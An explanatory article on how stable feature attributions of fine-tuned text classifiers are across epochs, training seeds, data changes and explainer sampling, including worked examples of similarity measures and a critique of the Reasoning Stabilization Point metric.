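# Do explanations of a language model stay the same during training? Measuring the stability of feature attributions across checkpoints, training runs and small changes to the data

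## What is a feature attribution, and what can make it change?

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each word of an input contributed to a model's output. Researchers use these scores to examine neural networks whose computations are too large to read directly. The scores depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so they can change whenever training continues or starts again from scratch. They can also change for reasons unrelated to the model.

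A sentiment classifier for film reviews reads a sentence and outputs a number, positive for praise and negative for criticism. If it outputs +1.5 for "The film is not bad", one possible attribution is +2.0 for "not", −0.5 for "bad" and zero for the other three words (these numbers are made up). According to this attribution, "not" raised the output and "bad" lowered it a little. The five scores add up to the output. Strictly, the scores belong to tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model splits its input into.

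### Fine-tuning, checkpoints and seeds

Most classifiers in this literature began as general-purpose language models already trained on a large body of text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on labelled examples of one task. The developer adds a small set of layers, called the classification head, which turns the model's internal representation of a text into a score for each class. The developer then adjusts the parameters in small steps, one batch of examples at a time. An epoch is one pass through the training set. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training.

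One fine-tuning run therefore produces several models. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs and computed attributions after each one. This gave five versions of each classifier, each with its own explanation of a given sentence. He compared these explanations on a probe set, a fixed set of inputs that the researcher explains at every checkpoint. His contained 500 examples from the validation data, which developers keep out of training. Because the inputs never change, any difference in attributions between two epochs has to come from the model.

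Training also involves chance. The computer draws random starting weights for the classification head, shuffles the training examples, and switches off a random selection of neurons at each step (dropout). A number called the seed determines all these random choices. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models on each of their datasets, using the same settings but a different seed for each model.

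### How explainers assign scores

An explainer is the method that computes an attribution. The simplest one in common use extends a habit from linear models, where the contribution of a feature is its coefficient times its value. A neural network has no single coefficient per word, but it has a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. A token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of numbers $x_t$. If $s$ is the output to be explained, usually the score of one class before its conversion into a probability, then gradient×input gives token $t$ the dot product of gradient and embedding, in the form that Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, state it:

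$$a_t = \nabla_{x_t} s \cdot x_t = \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{t,i}}\, x_{t,i}$$

This takes only one backward pass through the network, but the gradient describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient×input assigns $x$ an attribution of zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

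Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For a token with several embedding dimensions the score is the sum

$$a_t = \sum_i (x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\,(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_{t,i}}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat-function example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, which equals the function's whole rise. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and his co-authors recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and they found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral.

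*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for images. LRP starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron's share is divided among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score has reached the input tokens. Several versions exist for transformers, the architecture of current language models, but Arras and colleagues point out that some of them don't preserve the total score from layer to layer.

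SHAP takes its rule from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a feature's score as the change in output when that feature joins the input, averaged over every order in which the features could join. Suppose the made-up classifier outputs 0 for "The film is", −0.5 for "The film is not" and −3.0 for "The film is bad". Adding "not" before "bad" lowers the output by 0.5 and adding it afterwards raises the output by 4.5, so "not" scores +2.0 on average. The same calculation gives −0.5 for "bad", and these are the scores in the opening example. A text of 20 words has about a million subsets, so the usual version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a random sample of them and estimates the scores by regression.

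*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which also uses only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes copies of the text with random words deleted, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution scores.

Gradient×input, integrated gradients and LRP are deterministic, so they return the same scores every time if the parameters, input and settings are the same. Kernel SHAP and LIME use random sampling, so their scores can vary even when all of these are fixed. The choice of explainer also affects the scores, even without sampling. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the averaging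 rule behind SHAP splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Any study of change over time therefore has to use the same explainer throughout.

### Five sources of change

Two attributions of what looks like the same prediction can differ for at least five reasons, and an experiment can isolate one of them only by holding the others constant.

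| What changes | What has to stay fixed |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint | Training run, probe set, explainer, class to be explained |
| The seed | Pretrained model, training data and settings, input, explainer |
| The input, by a small edit | Parameters, explainer, predicted class |
| The training data | Pretrained model, training settings, probe set, explainer |
| The explainer's random draws | Parameters, input, explainer settings |

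An attribution also depends on which class it explains, which is easy to overlook. If a classifier calls a sentence negative after the first epoch and positive after the second, explaining the predicted class means explaining the negative score first and the positive score later. Dhayalkar avoided this by always explaining the score of the correct label. Comparisons between seeds usually avoid it by selecting which texts and models to compare. For example, Loncour and colleagues keep only compatible texts, on which all the models predict the same class, and only equivalent models, whose accuracies do not differ significantly.

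Changing the seed randomizes more in some studies than in others. In the 2026 experiments, the seed controls the head's starting weights, the order of the data and dropout. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) describes pairs of models that differ only in the starting weights of the added layers. Both designs keep the pretrained language model the same across seeds, so neither measures the effect of repeating the far more expensive pretraining with a new seed.

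A new seed could change the made-up classifier's SHAP scores even when its output stays the same. Suppose a second training run produces a model that also gives "The film is not bad" +1.5, but gives 0 to "The film is not" and only −1.0 to "The film is bad". Its exact SHAP scores are +1.25 for "not" and +0.25 for "bad", so "bad" now counts in the film's favour instead of against it. This change involves no sampling and happens because SHAP scores also depend on the model's outputs for fragments of the sentence, which differ between the two models.

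Tests with edited inputs keep the model fixed and check whether a harmless change of wording changes the scores. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, call an explanation stable if small changes to the input have a correspondingly small effect on it. This is awkward to test with text, because replacing "film" with "movie" removes one item from the list of scores and adds another, and an apparent synonym may alter the meaning.

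When the training data changes, the model has to be trained again. In one experiment, Dhayalkar put an artificial marker that matched the label in front of each training example with probability 0.8 and left the validation data clean. A retrained model can differ because of the new data or because of chance, and using the same seed does not fully separate the two, because removing even one example shifts the batches that follow. It is safer to train many models on each version of the data and compare the groups. Loncour and colleagues trained 100 equivalent models on each of two datasets, one of ordinary ten-word sentences and the other of the same sentences with their words shuffled.

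The last source, the explainer's own sampling, can outweigh the others. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports repeated runs of Kernel SHAP on a fixed BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, with only the sampler's seed changed. It compares runs by rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs put the words in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. With 200 samples per review, the average correlation was 0.16, and two runs shared about one of their five top-scoring words. With 8,000 samples, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took about two minutes instead of three and a half seconds. Attributions were less stable for longer texts. The paper's explanation is that a single word or phrase can decide the label, and a small sample may miss the combinations that reveal it. In the film example, if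 LIME's sample never included "The film is bad", the linear fit to the other three fragments would give −0.5 to "not" and +2.0 to "bad", nearly the reverse of the scores from all four.

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but later evidence on text is less reassuring. Burger and colleagues explained the predictions of three BERT-type classifiers with between 1,000 and 7,000 samples and compared the results with those from LIME's default of 5,000. Average similarity was 82% and 84% on two text collections and 71.5% on the longer IMDB film reviews. More recently, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied the training seed and the explainer's seed separately, on tabular data instead of text, and found that the ranking of features still varied with better sampling methods. The training seed generally mattered more on the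 small datasets, and the explainer's sampling mattered more on the large ones. This pattern may not hold for text classifiers, but the same method can be used to measure how much their explanations vary from the explainer's sampling alone. Without that measurement, a change in explanations between checkpoints is hard to interpret.

### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Stability, in all five senses, concerns whether scores stay the same. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. They imagine a judge who relies on a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also show why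 helpfulness to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. An explainer could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, but the highlighted tokens would have no connection with the model's computation.

Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) assessed plausibility by comparing attribution scores with the words that human annotators had marked as important. They assessed faithfulness by masking the top-scoring words and measuring how far the model's performance fell. Masking is only a proxy, since nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly and check the explanation against it. The thesis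 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different proxies rest on different assumptions.

Stability is easier to measure than either, but it is not a substitute for them. An explainer that always gave full credit to the first word would be useless, even though it would be perfectly stable across checkpoints, seeds and samples. A faithful explainer's attributions must change when further training changes how the classifier handles "bad".

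Most published explanations give readers no way to judge how stable they are. Dhayalkar observes that researchers typically report them as static snapshots, for instance after selecting the best checkpoint, and readers can easily draw broader conclusions from a snapshot. "This classifier relies on the word 'not'" is a claim about one set of parameters, and it requires at least that the explainer produce the same result when run twice on the same model. "Negation matters in film reviews" is a claim about the task, and a single training run is weak evidence for it because another, equally accurate run might have favoured other words. Zafar and colleagues describe two users who examine the same input with models from two such runs and get different important words.

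Sometimes other evidence can support the wider conclusion drawn from an attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find that a classifier of newsgroup posts was using the word "Posting" to tell atheism from Christianity. The training data supported this, since the word occurred in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A person refused a loan can't check an explanation this way. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, one SHAP run on a credit model ranked the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan highest. A second run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest instead. Hwang and colleagues advise treating the output of a single run as one draw from a distribution.

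## How is the difference between two explanations measured?

Two attributions of the same text are two lists of numbers, and researchers usually reduce the difference between them to a single number. They have several formulas for this, and the formulas can disagree even about which of two changes was larger. Suppose a classifier reads "the film is surprisingly good" after each epoch of fine-tuning, and an explainer gives each word the following share of the total (the numbers are made up):

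| | the | film | is | surprisingly | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Epoch 3 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Epoch 4 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Between epochs 2 and 3, weight moves from "film" and "is" to "surprisingly" and "good", but the ranking of the five words stays the same. Between epochs 3 and 4, "surprisingly" moves above "good", and the ranking of the other three words reverses, although each has a share of at most 0.10.

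### Measures for two lists

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank. If a text has $n$ words and the rank of word $i$ differs by $d_i$ between the two lists, then, provided there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is reversed. From epoch 2 to epoch 3 every $d_i$ is zero, so the correlation is 1. From epoch 3 to epoch 4 the squared differences add up to 10, and the correlation falls to 0.5. "The" and "film" account for 8 of those 10, although their combined share of the total is at most 0.14 in either epoch. Kendall's tau has the same range but is based on pairs of words. It is the fraction of pairs in the same order minus the fraction in the opposite order. Four of the ten pairs switch order between epochs 3 and 4, so tau is 0.2. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial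 Intelligence* (2026) uses tau for individual explanations, because tau is more sensitive to local swaps, and Spearman for overall trends.

Rank correlations leave out the size of the scores. This matters for text, because a sentence often has a few important words and many with scores near zero, whose order is close to arbitrary. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) applied six explanation methods to a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. For a sentence that compared a film to an insurance commercial, the six heatmaps looked alike, and nearly all of them marked "technically" as important, but the average tau between them was 0.01. The paper compared methods, not checkpoints, but the order of unimportant words can lower the correlation between two checkpoints in the same way.

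Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity between two lists of scores stays the same if every score in one list doubles. Pearson correlation is the same formula after subtracting each list's average from its scores, so it also stays the same if every score in one list rises by the same amount. Both measures depend mostly on the words with large scores.

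Total variation distance applies to lists of shares that add up to 1. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists, which equals the total share that would have to move to turn one list into the other. That total is 0.15 for the first step and 0.12 for the second. The distance does not depend on where the share goes, so moving 0.05 from "good" to "surprisingly" counts the same as moving 0.05 from "good" to "the".

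Many users see only the top few words of an explanation, and some measures compare only those. Jaccard@K% takes the top K% of tokens in each explanation and divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. Zafar and colleagues set K to 25 and found similar results with 10. In one of their examples, two separately trained models both classified a sentence praising "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. The models' top six tokens shared only "at" and "yarn", out of ten different tokens, so the Jaccard similarity was 0.2. For another sentence, the top five tokens were the same but in a different order, and the similarity was 1.

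Jaccard similarity leaves out the order and size of the scores within the top set, and everything outside it. It also depends on how many words the set includes. In the film example the top two words never change, so a comparison of the top two shows no difference in either step, while a comparison of the top three shows one in the second step. Small sets make the measure coarse. With three words, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Neely and colleagues point out that it is hard to find a systematic way to choose the cut-off across models and datasets. Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off by combining the overlaps of the top one, top two, top three words and so on, with declining weights. The researcher still has to choose how fast the weights decline, as *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) notes.

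For the film example, the measures give these values:

| Measure | Epoch 2 to 3 | Epoch 3 to 4 | Larger step | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.50 | Second | Size of scores |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.20 | Second | Size of scores |
| Pearson | 0.93 | 0.95 | First | Added constants, overall scale |
| Cosine | 0.97 | 0.98 | First | Overall scale |
| Total variation (a distance) | 0.15 | 0.12 | First | Order, which words exchange share |
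| Jaccard, top two | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither | Everything but membership of the set |
| Jaccard, top three | 1.00 | 0.50 | Second | Everything but membership of the set |

A researcher checking when this explanation stabilized would conclude that the changes were getting smaller if they used total variation, but larger if they used Spearman. The choice of measure has also affected published conclusions. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) examined attacks that edit a text to change its LIME explanation. Measures that were too sensitive made LIME look weaker than it was, those that were too coarse made it look more resilient, and none of the measures tested was ideal. It is safer to report one measure based on order or membership together with one based on size.

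### What absolute values and normalising discard

Explainers rarely return shares that add up to 1. Researchers compute the shares by taking the absolute value of each score and dividing it by the total, and both steps remove information.

Taking absolute values removes the direction of a word's influence. The two made-up training runs for "The film is not bad" gave "not" and "bad" SHAP scores of +2.0 and −0.5 in one run, and +1.25 and +0.25 in the other. As shares of the total absolute score, these become 0.80 and 0.20 in the first run and 0.83 and 0.17 in the second. The total variation distance is only 0.03, although "bad" has gone from counting against the film to counting in its favour. Some scores have no sign to begin with. Zafar and colleagues used the length of each token's attribution vector for their gradient-based explainers, and a length is never negative. Where scores do have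 signs, sign changes can be counted separately. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) computes the percentage of features whose sign differs between two explanations, excludes explainers for which it exceeds 15%, and then compares rankings for the rest.

Dividing each score by the sum of the absolute values keeps the signs without inflating the scores, as dividing by the plain total does when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. For example, scores of +2.0 and −1.9 add up to 0.1, so dividing by the total turns them into +20 and −19.

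Normalising removes the overall size of the scores. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give the same shares as scores of 0.02 and 0.005, so a checkpoint whose output hardly depends on the text can look the same as one that has learned the task. Normalising also makes each word's share depend on the scores of the other words. If three words score 1, 1 and 2 at one checkpoint and 1, 1 and 6 at the next, the shares of the first two fall from 0.25 to 0.125, although their own scores have not changed. A smaller share therefore does not mean that a word contributes less to the output.

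### How similar are unrelated explanations?

A similarity of 0.3 may be high or low, depending on how similar two unrelated lists would be by chance. The chance levels below are calculated using elementary probability and do not come from the studies.

If two lists rank their words at random, the three correlations average zero, but they vary widely in short texts. The standard deviation of Spearman's correlation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.5 for five words and 0.1 for 101 words. The value of 0.5 in the film example is therefore only one standard deviation above the average for random rankings.

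For Jaccard similarity, suppose each list marks a random quarter of the tokens. On average, a quarter of the tokens in the first set are also in the second. If each set contains $k$ tokens, they have about $k/4$ in common and $2k - k/4$ in total, so the similarity is about

$$\frac{1/4}{2 - 1/4} = \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.14$$

For the top 10%, the same calculation gives about 0.05. A Jaccard@25% of 0.5 is well above chance, although half the tokens in the combined set appear in only one of the two lists.

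*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* objects to cosine similarity because random vectors with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their cosine is close to zero. That is true of scores with random signs, but taking absolute values makes unrelated lists look similar. Two long, unrelated lists of scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, so a value of 0.8 would be weak evidence that two explanations agree. For total variation, two unrelated lists are on average $(n-1)/(2n-1)$ apart if every way of dividing the total among $n$ words is equally likely. That is 0.44 for five words and nearly 0.5 for a long text. Unrelated lists that put most of the total on one or two words tend to be further apart.

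Chance is a lenient standard, because an explainer may favour certain tokens regardless of what the classifier has learned. Zafar and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained model's classification head with a random one and comparing the two sets of attributions on texts where the predictions agreed. Averaged over four datasets and four models of the BERT family, the SHAP explanations had a Jaccard@25% of 0.29, twice the chance level of 0.14. For a simple gradient explainer the figure was 0.69, almost the same as the 0.68 between two fully trained models. The 0.68 was therefore no evidence that the two trained models had learned to use the same words, even though it was far above chance.

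### Comparing a hundred models at once

Comparing models in pairs becomes expensive when there are many of them, since 100 training runs form 4,950 pairs for every text. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, examined measures that treat all the runs together. They arrange the attributions of one text in an explanation matrix with a row for each of $m$ models and a column for each of $n$ words, so that $a_{s,w}$ is the score of word $w$ in the model with seed $s$. The average of the rows is the mean explanation. From this matrix they calculate a signal, a noise and their ratio, which Bogaert and Standaert had proposed a year earlier:

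$$S = \operatorname{Var}_w\!\big(\operatorname{E}_s[a_{s,w}]\big), \qquad N = \operatorname{E}_w\!\big(\operatorname{Var}_s[a_{s,w}]\big), \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{S}{N}$$

The signal is large when words have clearly different scores in the mean explanation, and the noise is large when a typical word's score varies from model to model.

Bogaert and colleagues then constructed cases in which the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is misleading. The following numbers reproduce two of them. In the first, model A gives four words the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and model B gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3. The models agree completely on which words matter more, and their Pearson correlation is 1. In the second, the two models' scores for the first and third words are exchanged, so that A has 0, 3, 2 and 5 and B has 2, 1, 4 and 3. The correlation drops to 0.12, but the signal, noise and SNR don't change, because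 the mean explanation is still 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the two scores for each word are still 2 apart.

Correlation has the opposite weakness. If A's original scores all rise by 1 and B's all fall by 1, the noise quadruples but the correlation stays at 1. The shift changes the explanation for someone who wants to know how much "good" added to the output, but not for someone who reads the attribution as a ranking of words.

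The SNR has other drawbacks. It averages the noise over all words, so it does not show whether one word is very unstable or all are slightly unstable. The signal is higher when the mean explanation has strong contrasts, and the unstated assumption is that people find such explanations better. Errors in estimating the mean also count as signal, so pure noise would give an SNR of about $1/m$ instead of zero, which is negligible for 100 models but 0.5 for two. The ratio also goes to infinity as the noise approaches zero. For these reasons, Bogaert and colleagues recommend comparing texts, models and settings by the average correlation between each model's explanation and the mean explanation instead. They add box plots of the scores for individual words, because the correlation does not show which words vary.

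An explanation that is included in the mean is partly being correlated with itself. Even if 10 explanations had nothing in common, each would have a correlation of about 0.32 with their mean. Bogaert and colleagues avoid this by cross-validation. They split the models into ten groups and correlate each explanation with the mean explanation from the other nine groups. *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers* (Bogaert, 2025) leaves out one model at a time instead and calls the result the Mean Correlation With Mean Explanation.

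This score is higher than the correlation between two individual models, and readers can easily confuse the two. The relation between them, which neither work gives, follows from two simplifying assumptions: all explanations have the same variance across words, and every pair of them has the same correlation $r$. Rescale each explanation to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance between a held-out explanation and the mean of $m$ others is then the average of $m$ covariances that all equal $r$, so it is $r$ too. The variance of the mean is

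$$\frac{1}{m^2}\big(m + m(m-1)\,r\big) = r + \frac{1-r}{m}$$

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the mean gives the correlation between the held-out explanation and the mean:

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/m}} \;\longrightarrow\; \sqrt{r} \quad \text{as } m \text{ grows}$$

A score of 0.7 from many models therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between any two of them, and a score of 0.5 to a correlation of 0.25. The score is useful to a reader who sees the mean explanation and wants to know how well it represents a single model, while the correlation between two models is useful to two users who compare explanations from their own models.

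If the noise is also independent from word to word, the SNR determines the correlation between two models through $r = \mathrm{SNR}/(1+\mathrm{SNR})$. Bogaert reports an SNR of about 0.25 for fine-tuned versions of the French language model CamemBERT. Under these assumptions, that would mean a correlation of 0.2 between two models and about 0.45 between one model and the mean.

The assumption of equal correlations can fail badly. Suppose half the models give one explanation, the other half give an unrelated one, and the models within each half agree perfectly. Every model then has a correlation of about 0.71 with the mean, almost the same as in the previous example, although the mean explanation now describes none of the models. Bogaert and colleagues leave open whether such clusters exist, and they can't be detected from the average score. A histogram of the pairwise correlations would show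 two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.

To put a confidence interval on the average, Bogaert and colleagues apply the Fisher transform, $F = \operatorname{arctanh}(\rho)$, to each model's correlation with the mean. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so their distribution is lopsided near that limit, and the transform makes it approximately normal. They then take the average $\bar F$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the transformed values and convert the limits back:

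$$\left[\tanh\!\left(\bar F - \frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right),\ \tanh\!\left(\bar F + \frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\right)\right]$$

They call this a 96% interval, while Bogaert's thesis calls the same formula a 95% interval. Two standard errors on either side cover 95.4% of a normal distribution, so the labels differ only in rounding. For example, if 100 models have an average $\bar F$ of 0.87, equivalent to a correlation of 0.70, and a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.73. This describes only the uncertainty of the average. Individual models in this example could have correlations with the mean anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.90. Each interval applies to a single text, and it is slightly too narrow because the means used in different folds share most of their models.

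### The noise floor

Chance levels show how different two explanations would be if they had nothing in common, while the noise floor is the difference that appears when nothing of interest has changed. To find the noise floor for an explainer that samples at random, a researcher runs it twice on the same model and input and compares the two results using the same measure as the rest of the study. Yang and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.16 between runs of Kernel SHAP. With the same settings, a correlation of 0.16 between two checkpoints would be no evidence that the model had changed.

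Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, ran SHAP ten times on the same text and classifier and took the median Jaccard@25% over all pairs of runs. They published only the difference in this similarity between scoring whole sentences and scoring tokens. For BERT on IMDB film reviews, the similarity was 62 percentage points higher for sentences. Since it cannot exceed 100%, it must have been 38% or less for tokens on at least half of the reviews, even though only the random samples differed between runs. Sentence scores were more stable because there were fewer units to sample, about ten sentences per review compared with more than 200 words. The advantage disappeared when they computed token scores first and added them up by sentence.

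When an experiment retrains a model and explains it again with a sampling explainer, the explanation can change because of the training or because of the explainer's random sampling. Hwang and colleagues separate these two sources of variation with what they call a dual-seed protocol. They first vary the training seed and keep the explainer's settings fixed, then keep one trained model fixed and vary the explainer seed. Five runs of each kind produce ten pairs of explanations per case. They compare each pair by Euclidean distance, Jaccard distance between the top three features, and rank-biased overlap.

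Their tabular datasets have 8 to 16 features per case and cover credit, income and diabetes prediction. On this data, SHAP fills in the value of each feature that it treats as absent from a random sample of 100 other cases, which the explainer seed selects. The model seed generally mattered more on the two small datasets (fewer than 1,000 cases each), and the explainer seed mattered more on the two large ones (about 45,000 each). When they reran the explainer on a fixed transformer model, the top-ranked feature differed in 43% of pairs on a large credit dataset, but in only 4% on a small one. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 cases reduced the share of pairs with different top-three sets on the large credit dataset from 49% to 19%.

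Hwang and colleagues emphasize that Euclidean distance gives an "illusion of stability". They compared each distance with a threshold, the lower end of a range derived from randomized explanations. In their main experiments, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for Euclidean distance. For the top three features, it reached 24% to 49% with the transformer model, depending on the dataset. Some of this contrast comes from the thresholds. The Euclidean threshold is calculated as if every case had a total attribution of 0.4, which makes it about 0.125 for the large credit dataset. Typical explanations there were within 0.01 of a reference computed from the full training data, so they had almost no chance of exceeding the threshold. The threshold for the top three features is lower than the smallest possible change, so replacing even one feature exceeds it. The raw frequencies are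 easier to interpret, and they support the more modest conclusion that small differences in scores often changed which features ranked highest.

These percentages do not apply to text. Kernel SHAP for text usually replaces an absent word with a fixed placeholder, so there is no background sample to vary. The main source of randomness is the choice of which subsets of words to try, and Hwang and colleagues' explainer seed does not reliably control that choice. This matters little for their three datasets with at most ten features, where the explainer can try every subset, but a text of 200 words has too many subsets to try them all. A version of the protocol for text classifiers would therefore need a seed that fixes the choice of subsets.

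A deterministic explainer such as integrated gradients adds nothing to the noise floor, so the floor is zero when comparing two checkpoints from one training run. When testing whether a change to the training data altered the explanations, the floor also includes the differences between seeds.

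## How do attributions change from one epoch of fine-tuning to the next?

In January 2026, Dhayalkar proposed a simple way to follow a classifier's explanations through fine-tuning. The method is to explain the same texts after every epoch, measure how much the explanations have changed since the previous epoch (explanation drift), and look for the point where the drift becomes small (the Reasoning Stabilization Point, or RSP). In his main experiment, drift fell early in training and the RSP was 3, out of five epochs, in every setting. The early fall is informative but has more than one possible cause, and the RSP of 3 is mostly a result of how the formula defines it.

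### From attributions to a drift curve

After each epoch $t$, Dhayalkar computes an attribution for every text in the probe set and normalizes the scores within each text. If $a_i^{(t)}$ is the resulting list of scores for text $i$, the drift of that text is 1 minus Spearman's rank correlation with the list from the previous epoch:

$$d_i^{(t)} = 1 - \rho\big(a_i^{(t-1)},\, a_i^{(t)}\big)$$

The drift is 0 if the ranking of the words has not changed and 2 if it has reversed, and it averages 1 for unrelated rankings. For the made-up attributions of "the film is surprisingly good", the drift is 0 from epoch 2 to epoch 3 and 0.5 from epoch 3 to epoch 4. Dividing all the scores of a text by the same positive number does not change their ranks, so normalizing does not affect the drift unless it also removes the signs.

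The average over all $N$ texts is the explanation drift of epoch $t$:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^{(t)}, \qquad t = 2, \dots, T$$

A run of $T$ epochs gives only $T-1$ values, because the first epoch has no predecessor. Together they form the drift curve. The RSP is the first epoch at which the drift, averaged over a window of $w$ epochs, is at or below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{RSP} = \min\Big\{\, t : \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} D_{t+k} \le \tau \Big\}, \qquad \tau = \operatorname{median}(D_2, \dots, D_T)$$

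With $w = 2$, the rule averages each epoch's drift with the next epoch's. The threshold is the median of the run's own drift curve. Dhayalkar presents this as an advantage because nobody has to tune the threshold on data from outside the training distribution.

His first experiment used DistilBERT and MiniLM on two tasks. In SST-2, the classifier decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. He trained each model on each task with three seeds and used gradient×input as the explainer. The RSP was 3.0 for all four combinations of model and task. Drift typically dropped to a low level early and stayed there, and validation accuracy changed only slightly after the RSP.

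Dhayalkar concludes that explanations stabilize by the time accuracy levels off, or earlier, and recommends the drift curve, which takes little compute, as an aid for choosing a checkpoint. But each run has only four drift values, and accuracy was also nearly flat in the later epochs, so it is hard to tell whether explanations or accuracy settled first.

### Why the RSP was 3

The results are identical for two models and two tasks. A short calculation, which is not in Dhayalkar's paper, gives a less interesting explanation for this than a regularity in how small transformers learn.

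Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If the drift falls at every step, the median is the average of the middle two, $(D_3 + D_4)/2$. The window that starts at epoch 2 has a higher average, $(D_2 + D_3)/2$, so it does not meet the condition. The window that starts at epoch 3 has an average equal to the median, so it does. The RSP is therefore 3 for every curve that falls at each step, no matter how steep it is or how high it ends.

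For example, drifts of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 give an RSP of 3, and so do drifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In the second case, the attributions of the last two epochs have an average correlation of only 0.4, which few people would call stable. If the drift rises at every step, the first window is already below the median and the RSP is 2. A model whose explanations change by more each epoch therefore counts as stabilizing sooner than one whose explanations settle down.

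The RSP can be 3 even if the drift curve doesn't fall throughout. It is 3 whenever the first of the four drifts is the largest and the first and smallest together exceed the sum of the other two, whatever the order of the last three. Any run with one big change at the start and small ones afterwards meets this condition, such as one with drifts of 0.50, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10. If the four values came in random order, the RSP would be 2 at least half of the time. Dhayalkar's consistent 3s are therefore evidence that drift was largest between the first two epochs, but his drift curves show this directly and in more detail.

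For a falling curve and a window of two epochs, the RSP depends only on the length of the run. It is $(T+1)/2$ if $T$ is odd and $T/2 + 1$ if $T$ is even (for runs of at least three epochs):

| Epochs in the run | RSP if drift always falls |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 11 |

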